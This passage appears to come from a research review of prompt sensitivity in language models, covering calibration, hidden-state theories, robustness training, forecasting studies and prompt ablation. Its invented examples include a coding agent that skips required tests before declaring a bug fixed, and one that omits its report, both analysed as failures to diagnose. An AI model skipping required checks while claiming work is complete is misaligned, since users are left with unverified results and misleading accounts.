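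These results suggest that a model will do worse when the correct output is unusual. But rewording a prompt changes the input and usually leaves the correct output the same, and McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input mattered much less than that of the output. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21 percent of ordinary sentences in a simple cipher and 11 percent of improbable ones. On three other tasks, the probability of the input had no significant effect on GPT-4's performance.

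McCoy and colleagues also tested wording directly by asking the models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. To make memorized answers less likely, they used numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of ten. Both models did significantly better when told at the start of the prompt that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Someone who knew the theory could have predicted this improvement, because the formula mostly appears online in discussions of temperature. But the models also improved when the prompt began with only a statement that they must return an answer based on an input, even though the researchers could not find any information that this statement added.

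In another test, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 percent of the time when the prompt gave them in digits, 39 percent in lowercase words, 35 percent in capitals and 17 percent in alternating capitals. Only the drop for alternating capitals was statistically significant, and people rarely write that way. Both models are several generations old, so these accuracies are weak evidence about current ones. The theory also leaves out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions.

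### Biases that calibration can remove

Besides GPT-3's bias towards frequent and recent answers, Zhao and colleagues identified a bias towards tokens that are common in general text. Sadrieh describes their remedy, *contextual calibration*, which measures these biases with an input that has no content.

The developer keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the question with something like "N/A". An unbiased model should then give every possible answer the same probability, so any imbalance must come from the rest of the prompt. In its simplest form, the correction divides each answer's probability by the probability it received for "N/A":

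p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) / p(y|N/A)

Suppose a prompt for labeling film reviews ends with two negative examples. When the input is "N/A" instead of a review, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.7 and "positive" 0.3. For a lukewarm review, it gives "negative" 0.6 and "positive" 0.4. Dividing the review probabilities by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.39 and 0.61. The corrected answer is "positive", because the review lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.7 to 0.6.

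Calibration lets a developer detect a biased prompt before any real question arrives, but the developer still has to run the model. It also requires a fixed list of possible answers, which a coding agent that can write any command doesn't have. The correction shifts the balance between two answers by the same factor for every question, so it can't fully remove sensitivity that depends on how well a prompt matches a particular question. Sadrieh found this kind of sensitivity on most of his datasets.

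Later variants include Batch Calibration, which estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs without known answers, and PriDe, which removes a model's preference for particular option letters by shuffling the options on a few questions. Sadrieh points out that developers have to repeat such measurements for each new setting. These corrections don't change the model, so its sensitivity returns when developers stop applying them.

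### Internal states that follow the words

Another explanation concerns how a model represents a prompt internally. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. If two prompts with the same meaning led to nearly the same hidden state, the model would give nearly the same output.

According to Sadrieh, a 2025 study by Mohamed Salim Aissi and colleagues found that models group prompts by shared words more than by shared meaning. For example, the hidden state for "delete the cache" might be closer to that for "delete the cart" than to that for "clear out the stored results".

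Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, express the link between hidden states and outputs as a formula. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts at the same layer, and let π(y|h) be the probability of the next token y given state h. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line near one point, gives

log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

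Here g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger in size than

‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Two prompts can therefore get very different outputs only if their hidden states are far apart or the output reacts strongly to small differences between states. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 20 apart. The log probability can then differ by up to 2, which means one prompt could make the token e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the other. It could also make no difference, if the states differ in a direction that doesn't affect this token.

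The formula assumes that the output changes smoothly with the hidden state and that the two states are close enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. It also covers only the next token, while an agent's action may take hundreds of tokens.

Liu and Chu tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions in twelve prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit from rising. An image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompt wording because they move equivalent prompts farther apart.

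The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A high limit allows a large difference in output but doesn't produce one. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled that model's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling, and some of the growth may come from vectors getting longer from layer to layer. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the states are far apart, which is the case the explanation relies on.

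The templates also differ in how they end. Some end with "Answer:", which makes an option's letter a likely next token. Others stop after the last option, where a model might reasonably start with a different word. Part of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from the form of the reply, as it did in some of the benchmark tests.

Liu and Chu also tried to show cause and effect by copying the hidden state from one prompt into the model while it processed the other. For Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without copying, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, or a factor of about 2. The pattern was the same in all the models. But some reduction was almost certain, because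 the later layers were working from a state produced by the other prompt. The experiment confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, but doesn't explain why some wordings move them in a harmful direction.

The approach predicts some differences between types of change. In most cases, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonym substitutions. This fits the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost far more accuracy to typos than to paraphrases. Other predictions are less useful to a prompt writer. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, a synonym in the second half of the template moved the state more than one in the first half, but in the largest Qwen model the first half mattered more. Liu and Chu also give opposite answers in the main text and an appendix on whether swapping a word has more effect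 than shifting the positions of words.

A developer can't use the formula to predict the effect of a new wording from the text alone, because finding h₁ at a late layer requires running the model on the new prompt through nearly all its layers. At that point, the developer could finish the run and look at the output.

### The analysis of 132,000 prompt variations

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability in the wording of prompts, which a reader could check without running a model. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variations of each of 12,000 instructions, then ran the originals and variations, 132,000 prompts in all, on Alibaba's Qwen-plus. Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

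For each instruction, they calculated the mean and the standard deviation of its eleven scores. Across all the instructions, the best-fitting line was

mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70, which means that the line accounts for 70 percent of the differences in mean score. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and suggest that performance and stability have common causes in the language of the prompt.

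Simple arithmetic could produce much of this pattern. Suppose every good answer scores 90 and every failure scores 20. If one of an instruction's eleven versions fails, the mean is 83.6 and the standard deviation is 20.1. If two fail, the mean drops to 77.3 and the standard deviation rises to 27.0. Occasional failures have this effect whatever their cause, so the mean and standard deviation would be correlated across instructions even if the tasks differed only in difficulty.

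The scoring may also have exaggerated the variation. Grok saw all eleven answers together and was instructed to give different scores to even slightly different answers. It compared every answer with the original instruction, but some variations had changed that instruction's meaning. One type added unrelated background, and another made the request vaguer with words such as "roughly" and "if applicable". Qwen could therefore lose points for following the prompt it received.

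Xie and colleagues next compared the words in the 3,247 instructions with above-median scores and below-median variation with those in the rest. The stable group had more domain terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast" and "step-by-step explanation". But an instruction that mentions an algorithm usually sets a different task from one that doesn't. If Qwen is good at programming, programming words will be common in the stable group even if they don't stabilize a prompt.

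To test whether such words help, the researchers built a program that adds domain terms and explicit directions to a prompt. The table shows the judge model's scores before and after this change, with 2,000 samples for each kind of task.

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
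| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |

This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the prompts and measured the result. Variation fell for every kind of task. In creative writing and health, it fell by half, but the mean score also dropped, so making a prompt more stable does not necessarily make the answers better.

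The added words also change what the prompt asks for. In one example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list becomes a request that names QuickSort, a sorting method. The answers vary less because the prompt's writer has ruled out other methods. Yang and colleagues similarly found that models meet stated requirements more consistently than unstated ones. It is reasonable to expect a vague prompt to give less stable results than a specific one, but the experiment does not compare two equally specific prompts that differ only in form.

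### Training on many phrasings

If nobody can reliably pick out the bad wordings, developers could try to make models insensitive to wording. The simplest method is to train a model on several phrasings of each example. Sadrieh compared this with more elaborate methods in his thesis, and *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reports a second comparison. Both comparisons use the same four models and largely the same setup, so the second is not independent confirmation.

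The researchers trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 and 8 billion on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 others with different tasks and new phrasings. They scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer in the same order.

Training on several phrasings helped the small models most when the test phrasing was bad. The best schedule in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison raised the small Llama's score on its worst phrasing from 0.210 to 0.363, and the small Qwen's from 0.308 to 0.449. Training for longer on a single phrasing did not produce the same gains. However, several of the methods lowered the larger Llama's worst score.

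In the thesis, adding more phrasings to training generally helped, with diminishing returns. Training on one good phrasing did not work as well, and the best phrasing was hard to guess. The two small models agreed on the best single phrasing for only about 30 percent of datasets.

The two comparisons differ on how to arrange the phrasings. The thesis recommends shuffling them all together, which gave the highest average score on three of the four models. Sadrieh and Štefánik got the most reliable gains on the worst phrasings by using only one phrasing in each training batch, though they consider shuffling acceptable too. In both comparisons, putting every phrasing of an example into the same batch worked poorly.

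### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Sadrieh suggests that different phrasings of the same example interfere with each other during training. For each training example, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters to make the right answer more probable. When a batch contains several phrasings of an example, the program averages their gradients. If one phrasing's gradient would raise a parameter and another's would lower it, the two adjustments partly cancel.

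In the small Llama, gradients from at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions for 57 percent of parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. In the larger Llama, phrasings conflicted on 63 percent of parameters. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

Different phrasings conflicted on 57 percent of parameters, but this figure overstates their disagreement because a single differing phrasing counts as a conflict. The datasets had about five usable phrasings each. If a coin flip set the direction for each of five phrasings, all five would agree on only one parameter in sixteen, and about 94 percent of parameters would show a conflict. The gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Training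 on different phrasings therefore has much the same effect on the model, with many differences in detail.

Sadrieh developed two methods to reduce the cancellation. The first, Prompt-TIES, works as follows:

1. For each phrasing, it sets the smallest 20 percent of the gradient values to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values and keeps the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the values that have this sign.

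Suppose four phrasings give one parameter values of +3, +2, +0.1 and −2. The ordinary average is about 0.8. If Prompt-TIES discards the 0.1 as too small, the remaining values add up to +3. Because that sum is positive, the method keeps only the positive values, +3 and +2, and averages them to get 2.5. The second method, Prompt-DARE, discards 20 percent of the values at random and scales up the rest to compensate before choosing the sign.

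On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance of a question's score across phrasings, compared with the other training methods. Sadrieh counted only questions that the model got right under at least one phrasing. The lowest variances were around 0.06. A question has a variance of 0.12 if the model answers it correctly under 86 percent of phrasings, and 0.06 if it does so under 94 percent. The small Llama lost some accuracy, while the small Qwen had higher accuracy and lower variance than with any other method.

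The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh had trained these with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. He suspects that LoRA prevents the gradients from combining properly, but he used it only on the large models, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of size. The larger models were also much steadier to begin with. Their best variances were below 0.03, so moving to a bigger model reduced sensitivity more than any of the training methods did.

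Greater consistency doesn't always mean better answers. The small Llama trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every phrasing on four of the six questions whose answers had varied most with ordinary training on many phrasings, but one of those four answers was wrong. A user could at least discover such an error by testing a single phrasing, which makes it easier to predict.

### Rewarding consistency directly

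Two older methods train for consistency more directly. PPCL adds a penalty whenever a model gives different outputs to different phrasings of the same example. Training then minimizes

prediction error + λ · JS(p, p′)

where p and p′ are the model's output probabilities under two phrasings, and λ sets how much consistency counts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. This is almost exactly what the claim about literal agents requires of a model.

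PPCL achieved this for the Llama models on new examples of the tasks and phrasings they had trained on, and it made their outputs more consistent than any other method did. This advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks and phrasings. In the thesis, PPCL gave the best results on the larger Llama, but on both Qwen models it did worse than ordinary training on one phrasing.

CoIN, the second method, uses *contrastive alignment*, which trains a model to give similar hidden states to different phrasings of the same example and different hidden states to different examples. If models are sensitive to phrasing because they group prompts by wording, this training should make them less sensitive.

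CoIN changed the hidden states as intended, but it compares them at the end of the correct answer, while a model in use has only the prompt. At the end of the answer, hidden states were more similar between phrasings of the same example than between different examples by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.06 for other methods. At the end of the prompt, CoIN's advantage was no more than 0.03 on the Qwen models, and it did worse than the best of the simpler methods on the Llama models.

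Sadrieh therefore retrained the two small models with the comparison at the end of the prompt. The difference in similarity there rose to 0.61, the highest of any method, but the models did not become less sensitive. The small Llama's average score fell by 0.4 points and the small Qwen's by 4.4. Across the other training methods, better grouping by meaning had accompanied higher scores, but producing that grouping deliberately did not help. This counts against the idea that poor grouping is the main cause of prompt sensitivity, although the test covered only two small models and one way of changing their hidden states.

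In Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40 to 57 percent of average performance after all this training. Commercial models may respond differently, because none of the models tested had gone through reinforcement learning, a later training stage common in modern models, and most test questions had short answers from a fixed list. The small spread that Seleznyov and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 shows that a model can be fairly steady on average, but it doesn't identify which part of the training made it steady.

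### Applying the theories to the omitted report

The user in the invented example could not have predicted from any of these theories that the coding agent would often omit its report once the instruction became a bulleted list.

Both versions ask for the same ordinary report, so the theory about improbable outputs predicts no difference. The request comes last in both, so a bias towards recent text gives no reason to expect one either. The two versions contain almost the same words and are equally specific. Their hidden states probably differ, but the user can't see them, and knowing the size of the difference wouldn't tell the user whether it made the report more or less likely.

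A reader who knew the theories could better warn which other prompts are risky. A prompt is riskier if it is full of typos, asks for something models rarely write, or gives a set of examples in which the last several have the same answer. A prompt's author can fix the typos and reorder the examples before running anything.

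## Studies of whether people or models can foresee the effect of a wording

Prompt sensitivity would only slightly weaken the case for literal agents if people could predict which wordings a model handles badly, because they could avoid those wordings even without knowing why they fail. Only a few researchers have tested this kind of prediction, and most of them studied a slightly easier task than identifying which of two clear wordings a model will handle badly.

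### PromptSET

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, set a task in which a forecaster predicts whether a model will answer a given prompt correctly. Their dataset, PromptSET, contains about 115,000 prompts based on 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, wrote nine rewordings of every question and then answered all ten versions.

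The researchers compared three forecasting methods. The simplest was to ask Llama or Mistral whether it could answer the prompt. For the second, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on 70 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The third used techniques from search engine research that estimate from a query alone whether a search will go well. Some of these techniques measure how specific the query's words are, while another, BERT-PE, learns from past results.

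The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. Where the results for the two answering models differ, it gives both.

| Forecaster | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| *Always predict a wrong answer* | *52–55* | *89* |
| Asking Llama | 47–49 | 17 |
| Asking Mistral | 50–52 | 37 |
| Measures of word specificity | 48–51 | 53–57 |
| BERT | 66 | 53 |
| BERT-PE | 65–66 | 71 |

The first row is not in the paper, but it follows from the published scores. Let A be a forecaster's accuracy. Let R be its recall, the share of correctly answered prompts that it predicted would succeed, and P its precision, the share of its predicted successes that came true. The share of all prompts that the model answered correctly is then

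π = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

On HotpotQA, BERT-PE has an accuracy of 0.710, a recall of 0.594 and a precision of 0.217, which together imply that about 11 percent of prompts succeeded. Always predicting failure would therefore be right about 89 percent of the time, well ahead of every method in the study. On TriviaQA, the best method beats always predicting failure by 11 to 14 points.

When correct answers are this rare, accuracy can understate what a predictor has learned, because a rule that never predicts a correct answer can still score well. BERT-PE did learn something about HotpotQA, since its predictions of a correct answer were right 22 percent of the time, about twice the rate for prompts in general. BERT's accuracy of 53 percent on HotpotQA is inconsistent with its published precision and recall, so that figure is best ignored.

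Razavi and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle to predict whether a model will answer a given wording of a question correctly. Their results may even overstate how well these methods foresee the effects of wording, since a forecaster can do fairly well by recognizing hard questions. If a model hasn't learned an obscure fact, it will probably fail all ten versions of a question about it, and a forecaster can predict those failures without considering the wording. A stricter test would use only questions that the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others, and would score forecasters on predicting which versions fail.

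When the model answered the original question correctly, it usually answered many of the rewordings correctly too, but when it got the original wrong, it typically answered only one version in ten correctly. It also did better on rewordings closer to the original. Developers can use both patterns to predict how the model will handle a rewording, but the first requires running the model on the original question, and developers can't tell from either which rewordings will be exceptions.

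Two of the paper's examples show why some of these exceptions are easier to foresee than others. Llama correctly answered a question about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, but failed when the question asked for the "geographical location". A careful reader might expect this failure, because the new version no longer asks for a city. The other question asked which actor played Newman in *Seinfeld* and also appeared in *The Exes*. After a rewording that still asked for the actor's name, Llama answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" instead of Wayne Knight. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this error from the text.

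### Models that forecast their own behavior

The models were poor at predicting their own success. Llama predicted success on about 93 percent of the HotpotQA prompts, but the models answered about 11 percent correctly. Both are small models from 2024, and larger ones may make more accurate predictions.

A more recent study also found that models misjudge themselves, though it removed information from the prompt instead of rewording it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that work with images and text how often their answers would change if they received only one kind of input, then measured how often they did. It also tried alternative phrasings of the forecasting question. In 52 of the 64 comparisons that used one, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in only four did they change less often. A model therefore seems likely to overstate its stability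 when asked about it, however the user phrases the question.

### People who write prompts

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts, using models that are now several generations old. According to a summary in *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025), such people struggle partly because they generalize too much from single examples. For example, a user might change a sentence, see a better answer, and conclude that the new sentence is better.

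Output varies from run to run, so this inference often fails. Suppose the doctor is male in 50 percent of the stories one prompt produces and in 80 percent of the stories another produces. A user who reads one story from each prompt will find doctors of the same gender half the time. One time in ten, the first prompt will give a male doctor and the second a female one, which is the opposite of the real tendency.

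Hedderich and colleagues built a tool called Spotlight for this problem. It generates many outputs from each of two prompts, looks for combinations of words that occur much more often in one set than in the other, and shows them to the user. The researchers tested several search methods on artificial sets of stories with the 50 and 80 percent figures used above. Two of the more cautious methods missed the difference with 10 stories per prompt but found it with 50. Using Spotlight, the researchers also found that changing a fictional doctor's surname drastically changed the gender balance of a model's stories. In a user study, the word patterns helped people understand how two sets of outputs differed. Spotlight helps people notice an effect after the model has run, but it doesn't predict which surname will cause it.

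Teaching may help people write better prompts. Tran (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tested a 45-minute lesson for people with no background in computer science. The lesson probably made them modestly better at specifying what they wanted a program to do. However, stating a goal more clearly is a different skill from predicting which of two clear wordings a model will follow.

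*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts that ChatGPT users wrote in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, of 14.9 percentage points, was a shift from stating the requested action explicitly to leaving the system to infer it. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have come to expect models to infer what they mean. If so, a new model that interpreted prompts more literally would surprise many of them, even if it behaved exactly as its developer described. Someone might be able to foresee its errors from the prompt, but only by reading the prompt literally.

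### What people expect after seeing a model answer

Most users learn what a model can do by watching it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, trained BERT to predict them, and used it to estimate what people would expect from eight models, including GPT-4.

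They scored the match between expectations and performance with

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated chance of a correct answer, and α sets how much wrong answers count compared with right ones. The person should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99.

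With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 percent threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99 percent threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do worse because people trust them where they shouldn't.

The reversal is small. At the 99 percent threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so their order may not mean much. That threshold puts so much weight on wrong answers that the score is close to one minus people's average confidence that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. This implies that their confidence on those questions averaged a bit over 60 percent, whichever model they had observed. GPT-4's lead at the lower threshold could come largely from answering more questions correctly. These figures give little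 sign that seeing one answer taught people where any of the models would fail.

In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a football player held after several swaps, and people who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. The two problems differed in meaning because the players started in different positions, but people would make the same inference if the second problem were only a rewording of the first.

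Vafa and colleagues also show why a more predictable model can be more useful than a more capable one. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with single-variable ones too, and get wrong answers. The first model is less capable, but its user is more likely to give it only problems it can solve. This supports the motive behind literal agents, provided that literalness does make a model easier to predict.

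### Errors on easy tasks

People can predict broad trends in a model's errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks. It used a survey to rate every question by the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" was rated 18, for example, and a sixteen-letter anagram 97. For almost every combination of model and task, accuracy fell as this rating rose.

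But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions, and using larger models did not reliably eliminate these mistakes. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though as an exception it was nearly perfect on easy science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on the easiest questions. Users could not find a range of tasks easy enough to give the models without checking the answers.

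Zhou and colleagues also wrote each task in 15 phrasings that people would naturally use. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more stable across phrasings, but some instability remained at every level of difficulty. A model could fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed at "3913 + 92 =". Because the sum is the same, a person could not have predicted from its difficulty which wording would fail.

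The strongest model in either study is GPT-4, from 2023. Current models do far better at arithmetic, so these error rates are out of date. Both surveys are worth repeating with current models, because people's expectations have changed too.

### Why intuition about people can mislead

People are sensitive to wording too. Survey researchers have known for decades that respondents tend to agree with statements, favor options near the top of a written list, and answer differently when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow". If models reacted in the same ways, prompt writers could predict many effects by imagining how they would respond themselves.

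*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes in wording affect models' answers as they affect people's, using nine models from the Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 generation. The researchers took opinion questions from Pew Research surveys and changed them in five ways known to shift people's answers and three ways known not to, such as adding typos or swapping letters inside words. They collected 50 answers from each model to every version of a question and compared how often it chose the relevant options.

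No model matched people on all five biases, and some models' answers shifted significantly in the opposite direction. Every model's answers also changed in response to at least some of the supposedly harmless typos and scrambled letters. Llama-2 70B came closest to people, but these changes still affected its answers in the tests for three of the five biases.

Training Llama-2 on human feedback made its responses to changes in wording and spelling less like people's. The chat versions tended to be less affected by loaded wording than the original models, but more affected by misspellings. In 23 of the 29 settings where a spelling change significantly affected both versions, the effect was larger for the chat version. A prompt writer who relied on intuition would attend to a leading phrase and ignore a typo, even though the typo might matter more.

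Even when a model confidently gives the same answer many times, that doesn't show it will give the same answer after a rewording. People who feel strongly about a subject are less affected by how a question is phrased, but in seven of the nine models, the size of the shift had no clear relation to how consistently the model had answered the original question.

Agreement between models and people on one wording can also be misleading. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) proposes a harder test that changes a few words in a scenario to give it a very different meaning. A model that relies on overall text similarity might keep its rating nearly the same, while people change theirs. The high correlation on the original scenarios doesn't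 rule this out.

Researchers' intuitions about people can also be wrong. Tjuatja and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions. They had assumed that people would not do well with such instructions, but their later experiment with human participants disproved this. Researchers therefore need to test both models and people before claiming that models read instructions less sensibly.

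### Forecasting one output and forecasting a rate

It may be possible to predict how many wordings will fail even if nobody can tell which ones will. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a coding agent, in their own words, to delete temporary files and report what it removed. The agent always omits the report for 100 of the wordings and always provides it for the other 900, and nobody can tell by reading a wording which group it belongs to.

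For any single wording, the best guess is that the report will appear. This is right 90 percent of the time, but it doesn't warn a single one of the 100 users who will get no report. A forecast for the next 1,000 users can be much more useful. If they write similar requests, independently of one another, and the model stays the same, the number of failures should again be around 100. The standard deviation of the difference between the two groups is

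√(2 · 1000 · 0.1 · 0.9) ≈ 13.4

so there is roughly a 95 percent chance of between 74 and 126 failures. The unpredictable effects of individual wordings largely cancel out, as item-level flips do in a benchmark average.

Real experiments also find that averages are steadier than single outputs. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) asked 13 models for "a metaphor about time" and "a metaphor involving time", and collected 650 responses to each wording. Most measures of similarity among the responses were close for the two wordings, though "involving" gave modestly more variety across the whole set. The comparison covered only one topic.

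Rewording can also have systematic average effects. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, trained models on specific types of paraphrase and used them to reword instructions. The reworded instructions improved results by an average of about 6 percent on writing titles, completing texts and summarizing. This gain is useful to someone who rewrites thousands of prompts, but some individual prompts can get worse even when the average improves.

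A forecast of the average failure rate helps a company whose customers write their own requests. It is less useful to a company that uses one system prompt for every job. In the example, that company has a one in ten chance of having chosen a wording that fails every time, so its own failure rate is either 0 or 100 percent rather than the 10 percent average. A few test runs would reveal the problem, since the agent always behaves the same way with a given wording. A real model's failures are partly random, so the company would need more runs.

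In either case, the forecast comes from running the model, and reading the instructions more carefully would not improve it. The forecast can still guide decisions about safeguards. A company that expects one request in ten to go wrong, without knowing which, might accept missing reports but require confirmation before the agent deletes anything.

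## Tracing errors back to instructions: ablation, attribution and incident reports

Developers can sometimes trace an error that nobody foresaw. After an agent fails, its developer can take the prompt that produced the failure and change it piece by piece until the failure stops. Researchers call this *ablation*.

### Removing one line and counting again

A careful ablation has four steps:

1. Run the failing prompt many times, with the same model version and settings, and count how often the error occurs.
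2. Remove one line and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the shortened prompt equally often and compare the two rates.
4. Put the line back in different words and count again.

The last step is easy to skip, but it separates the effect of a line's meaning from the effect of its wording.

In an invented example, a coding agent's system prompt requires it to run a project's tests before declaring a bug fixed. But the prompt also contains the line "Don't waste the user's time on unnecessary steps", and the agent often skips the tests. The developer runs three versions of the prompt 20 times each.

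| Version of the prompt | Runs that skip the tests |
|---|---|
| Line present | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Line reworded as "Leave out unnecessary steps, to save the user time" | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Line removed | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Removing the line lowers the failure rate by 55 points. Rewording it without changing the rule lowers the rate by 40 points, nearly three quarters as much, so the wording seems to matter more than the rule. A developer who tested only removal would have blamed the rule instead of its wording.

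Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty, though. If two versions fail at rates p and q in n runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way. The effect of removal is therefore 55 points give or take 25, and the effect of rewording is 40 give or take 28. Both are very probably real. The remaining 15 points between rewording and removal have a margin of 25, so they could be nothing.

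The developer can't yet say that the wording matters more than the rule. The difference between the 40 points and the 15 is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 48, because the uncertain count for the reworded line enters both figures. Twenty runs are too few to settle the question, but about 75 runs of each version would be enough if the rates stayed the same. Even then, the result would apply only to this rewording, and another might do better or worse.

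A developer who doesn't know which line to suspect has to test them all, which takes 1,000 runs for 50 lines at 20 runs each. Some harmless lines will also look responsible by chance. If the agent fails 70 percent of the time, removing a harmless line will still give ten or fewer failures in 20 runs about 5 percent of the time. With 50 harmless lines, two or three removals will therefore appear to cut the failure rate by at least 20 points. New runs without those lines would show that most of them are harmless.

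### Lines that act together

Removing one line at a time works well only if each line has a separate effect. Suppose the prompt also says "Finish as quickly as possible", and either line is enough to make the agent skip the tests. The agent skips them 70 percent of the time with either line or both, and 10 percent of the time with neither. A developer who removes each line in turn sees no change and wrongly concludes that neither line causes the problem.

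Now suppose that the error needs both lines, so the agent fails 70 percent of the time with the pair and 10 percent otherwise. Each line then appears to account for the whole 60 points. With r for the failure rate, the developer can measure how far two lines depend on each other with

interaction = r(both) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither)

If two lines of a prompt together raise the error rate by 60 points, their interaction is −60 points when either line alone is enough to cause the full increase, +60 when the increase needs both, and zero when their separate effects add up to it. Measuring the interaction requires testing the prompt with both lines, with each line alone, and with neither. A 22-line prompt has 231 pairs of lines and about 4.2 million possible combinations of lines.

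*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used this design on *skills*, which are ready-made instructions that developers add to an agent's prompt for one type of work. Across nine models, the average pass rate on data-science tasks was 67.5 percent with a basic procedure, 68.5 with worked examples added, 67.3 with reference notes added, and 67.5 with both. The interaction is −0.8 points, which is close to zero. The rate with no skill was 68.3 percent, so none of the parts had a reliable effect.

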